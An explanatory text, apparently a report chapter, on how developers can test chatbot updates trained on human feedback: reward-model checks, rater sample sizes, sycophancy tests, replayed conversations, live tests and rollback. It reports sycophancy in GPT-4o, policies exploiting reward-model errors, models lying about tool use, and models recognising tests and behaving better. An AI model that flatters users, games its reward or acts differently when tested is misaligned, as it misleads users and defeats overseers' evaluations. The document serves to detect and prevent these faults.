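In May 2025, OpenAI's release process did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. That October, OpenAI published tests for emotional reliance and reported that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a harder version of the tests, in which simulated users react to each reply over a long conversation. The new model scored lower on emotional reliance than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant,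 and live tests showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model before the company's own staff use it widely. The tests are followed by a period of restricted internal use. OpenAI introduced both because of Astra's ability to hack and act autonomously, so they don't show that flattery alone would stop a launch.

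In its release note *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI lists stilted answers in Japanese and Korean among the model's limitations and acknowledges that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks". Outsiders can't easily judge whether expert testers now have more influence, because published scores don't record disagreements inside the company.

In the Russian site TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses change over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had grown worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

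### Fresh labels for the reward model

Before anyone judges the new policy as a whole, developers first test the reward model on new comparisons of the candidate policy's own answers. They keep these comparisons out of training and count how often the reward model picks the answer that people chose. This test detects a reward model that has gone out of date, as Meta's did within a month, but it misses any bias that the reward model shares with the people who labeled the new comparisons.

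Developers could instead use a public benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons that each have an agreed better answer. Benchmarks are easy to run and allow different reward models to be compared, but they only weakly predict how a policy trained with a given reward model will perform. Their answers come from other models, so they may not reveal the reward model's mistakes that the new policy has learned to exploit.

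Accuracy also depends only on which answer scores higher, while the size of the gap affects training. Suppose one reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores the better answer only 0.01 points higher. If β is 0.1 and both answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy gives the better one 52.5% of the time. A second reward model gets one prompt in ten wrong but separates the answers by 0.5 points. Its optimal policy gives the better answer about 89% of the time, although its benchmark accuracy is 10 percentage points lower. Developers could fix the first model's problem with a smaller β, but they couldn't detect the problem from its accuracy score.

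Recent evidence from trained policies is thin and mixed. Across the eight versions that Meta tested on users, the reward model's win rate on user prompts had a correlation of about 0.5 with the change in engagement breadth and 0.1 with the change in depth. Without version 12, the correlation with depth rises to about 0.55, so eight versions are too few to draw firm conclusions from. Han and colleagues' heart model did far better, but only on policies that had not been trained to earn hearts. Both studies compared the reward model's ratings of whole policies with users' behaviour. A public benchmark is a less direct test, so there is little reason to expect it to predict that behaviour better.

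A second reward model, trained on different comparisons, can show whether the policy is exploiting chance patterns in the first model's data. This check won't catch a bias that both sets of comparisons share.

### Side-by-side judgments by new raters

Next, people who supplied none of the training labels should compare the old and new policies' answers without knowing which is which. If the reward model scores the new policy's answer higher much more often than these raters prefer it, the policy is probably overoptimised for the reward model. Side-by-side comparisons miss biases that most people share, and faults that appear only over a long conversation or after someone has followed the advice.

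Small improvements take a surprising number of judgments to confirm. To distinguish a win rate p from 50%, developers need about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

comparisons. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a win rate of 52%, the top of the fraction is 1.40 and the bottom is 0.02. Their ratio is 70, and its square is 4,900.

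If 20% of the labels flip at random, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51.2%, and the number of labels needed rises to about 13,600. This is the same 2.8-fold increase as in the earlier calculation for flipped labels.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed, clean labels | Comparisons needed, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 13,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 2,200 |
| 60% | 190 | 540 |

Making 13,600 comparisons at a minute each would take about 227 hours. The smallest gain that Meta's annotators recorded before launch was a win rate of 50.2%, and confirming it would take about 490,000 comparisons. A team that releases weekly can't check gains that small one at a time. It could instead compare the latest version with one from several rounds earlier, since the differences have had time to accumulate.

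The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent. If each rater judges 20 pairs, and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of judgments nearly doubles. It is therefore better to ask many raters for a few judgments each.

### People who gave the feedback

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found that users often missed harmful updates to a model they had corrected, but that a better choice of examples helped.

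The study's 280 participants trained an agent that moved around a small grid. It gained points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for collecting red ones, stepping in lava or taking too long. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then selected the ready-made policy that best matched all their corrections so far. Participants in three of the four groups compared the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

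One group saw the two policies demonstrated on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically, and 65% of its updates raised the agent's average score across 18 boards.

When an update was harmful overall, people who saw the familiar board made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, so they usually kept the worse policy. Those who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Their final agents also had the highest average score, at 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, so asking people which kind they liked would not have identified the useful one.

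Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result on harmful updates to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps. The familiar board may also have misled people. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, while 65% improved the average score across boards. So at least 9% of updates improved the score on the corrected board but not the average.

Chatbot developers could apply the same idea by showing raters the prompts on which the old and new policies differ most. But Solomon and colleagues used the true scores to find the most revealing board, and nobody has those for a chatbot, so developers would need a substitute, such as new answers that the old policy was very unlikely to give. They would still need a random sample to estimate the overall win rate, because the selected prompts don't show how often the changes matter.

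### Questions with known answers

Factual and sycophancy tests compare a model's answers with a key that doesn't depend on what raters like. A good sycophancy test asks each question in several ways. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when the user expresses no view, 55% when the user suggests a wrong answer, and 95% when the user suggests the right one. The wrong suggestion lowers its accuracy by 25 percentage points. Without the neutral version, a tester might mistake the 55% for ignorance. The test also needs the correct suggestions, because otherwise a model that always contradicted the user would get a perfect score.

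Such tests can catch a policy that has become more pleasing and less accurate, but they miss faults where no answer key exists. For example, when GPT-4o urged people to act on impulse, the fault was often the encouragement rather than any false statement.

The grading used to test a model also needs checking. To check GPT-5 for factual errors, OpenAI used a language model with web access as a grader, and people agreed with its judgments on 75% of claims. Researchers examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Graders can also mark acceptable responses as violations. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

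Answer length can also distort scores. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9. The older model's answers were 28% longer, and after a correction for length both models scored 49.6. Without the correction, developers might have concluded that the newer model gave worse health advice.

A fixed test also lets developers compare a new version with much older ones. Suppose inappropriate agreement starts at 5% and rises by 1 percentage point with each update. Developers would need about 8,200 answers from each version to detect the first rise, to 6%. After ten updates the rate would be 15%, and about 140 answers from each version would be enough to distinguish the latest from the original. The rate could triple without any update failing the test if developers compared only neighbouring versions.

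Developers can keep adding to these tests as users report problems. OpenAI tests new models on past conversations in which users flagged a factual error. This shows whether an old fault has returned, provided the conversations are not used for training.

### Replaying real conversations

Before releasing a new policy, developers can find out how it would have replied in real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this. The company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then counts unwanted behaviours, such as lying about tool use.

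*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared predictions for 20 behaviours, recorded before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, with what happened afterwards. It also tested the method retrospectively on earlier releases, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate was about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. In the GPT-5.4 study, when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

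Replays also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. But it correctly classified nearly all the examples from traditional, mostly artificial tests as tests.

The method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded or whether flattery would have built up. Early experiments with longer simulations did not improve OpenAI's estimates, but the company's announcement doesn't list sycophancy among the behaviours it tracked.

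Outside auditors could use a similar test without access to private data. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

### A limited release to random users

The next test is a randomised live test like Meta's, in which a small share of users get the new version. Because users are assigned at random, a holiday or a change in the news affects both groups equally. This test catches problems that appear only in real use, such as users abandoning the new version. It can also show that the reward model mispredicted what users would like, as it did for Meta's version 12.

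A live test misses faults that users enjoy unless developers measure something besides enjoyment. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025, they included no measure that could show sycophancy in enough detail. For GPT-5, the company also graded a random sample of replies for sycophancy, which gave the live test a chance of catching it even if users liked it.

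Developers need large samples to detect changes in rare harms. If a dangerous kind of reply occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations and an update doubles that rate, they would need to check about 235,000 conversations from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. People can't read that many, so developers have to rely on automatic graders and have people check the conversations the graders flag.

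Frequent checks also increase the number of false alarms. If developers check the accumulating results five times and act whenever a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, a harmless update will set off an alarm about 14% of the time. They can reduce this rate by using a stricter threshold for each check. When the possible harm is serious, though, pausing an update unnecessarily may do less harm than pausing it too late.

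### Follow-up over weeks

Some effects take longer to appear than a live test usually lasts. The appeal of a warm model can fade, as it did over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and advice can turn out badly long after the user has rated it. For this reason, OpenAI promised in its first statement to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

To measure long-term effects, developers can leave a small random group on the old version for several weeks. They should keep counting people who stop using the product, because otherwise approval can appear to rise just because unhappy users leave. For example, suppose 70% of users like an update and 30% dislike it. If half of those who dislike it leave within a month, and nobody else leaves or changes their mind, 82% of the remaining users like it.

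Follow-up can catch fading appeal, growing dependence and regret, but it can't isolate the effect of one update if the company releases a new version every week. After four weeks, at least three newer versions will have gone out, each trained partly on reactions to the one before. Comparing people kept on the old version with everyone else then measures the combined effect of all the updates, which is still useful for detecting slow drift. Keeping people on an old version also delays improvements for them, including safety fixes, so the group should be small.

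### Rolling back

Developers need to be able to restore the previous version quickly if a release turns out to be harmful. This requires storing the old policy, its system prompt and the software that runs it, and agreeing in advance which results will trigger a return. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt first because that was faster. It later noted that system prompt changes affect a model's output less than further training does.

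A rollback removes the faulty policy but not the feedback people gave on it or the reward it was trained on. People rated the sycophantic GPT-4o for several days, and any team that pooled such ratings with its other data would train later reward models on them. Developers should set that feedback aside until they have checked it, though it may still be valuable because it includes thumbs-downs from people who noticed the fault. They also need to correct the reward, because training another policy on it would probably bring the fault back.

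Restoring an old version of a model also restores its faults, including any that the update had fixed. Restoring it can't reverse decisions people made on the updated model's advice, or any change in how much they trust the model.

### Why approval can't test for a bias in approval

OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward for its April 2025 update, and its live tests also used such ratings as one of their measures. If an update trained on approval gets more approval, the training has worked as intended, but that doesn't show whether the answers are better.

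Suppose an update lowers the true quality of answers by 0.5 points but makes them more flattering, which adds 1.5 points to how much people like them. Raters see an improvement of 1 point and choose the new version about 73% of the time. A new panel with the same liking for flattery will also choose it 73% of the time, and thumbs ratings in a live test will probably favour it too. All three results measure true quality plus the same bias, so they are not separate confirmations. Raters unaffected by flattery would choose the new version only 38% of the time. Even if they made up half of the new panel, the new version would win about 55% of comparisons.

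New raters help only to the extent that their biases differ from those of the people who supplied the training data. Like Shapira and colleagues, the newsletter Interconnects, writing after the GPT-4o update, pointed to the risk of letting the same person write the prompt and judge the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

At least one test therefore has to use evidence that a more pleasing answer can't change, such as an answer key or a record of how the advice turned out. Where no such evidence exists, experts with time and sources can help. OpenAI's testers judged GPT-4o partly against the company's written principles for its models, and they were the ones who noticed that something was wrong. Testers could have blind spots too, so their doubts are best treated as a reason to write a new test before deciding on the release.

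### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model is much less accurate on fresh labels | It is out of date | Retrain it before updating the policy |
| The reward model prefers the new version far more often than new raters do | Overoptimisation | Use an earlier checkpoint and collect labels on the new policy's answers |
| Approval rises while factual or sycophancy scores get worse | A shared liking for pleasing answers | Hold the release and reduce the weight on approval |
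| Scores look good but expert testers are uneasy | A fault that no test measures | Delay the release and write a test for it |
| Every update passes, but the latest version does worse than a much older one | Slow drift | Find where the decline began and retrain from before it |
| Complaints or harmful replies increase after release | A fault that the earlier tests missed | Roll back, set the new feedback aside and correct the reward |
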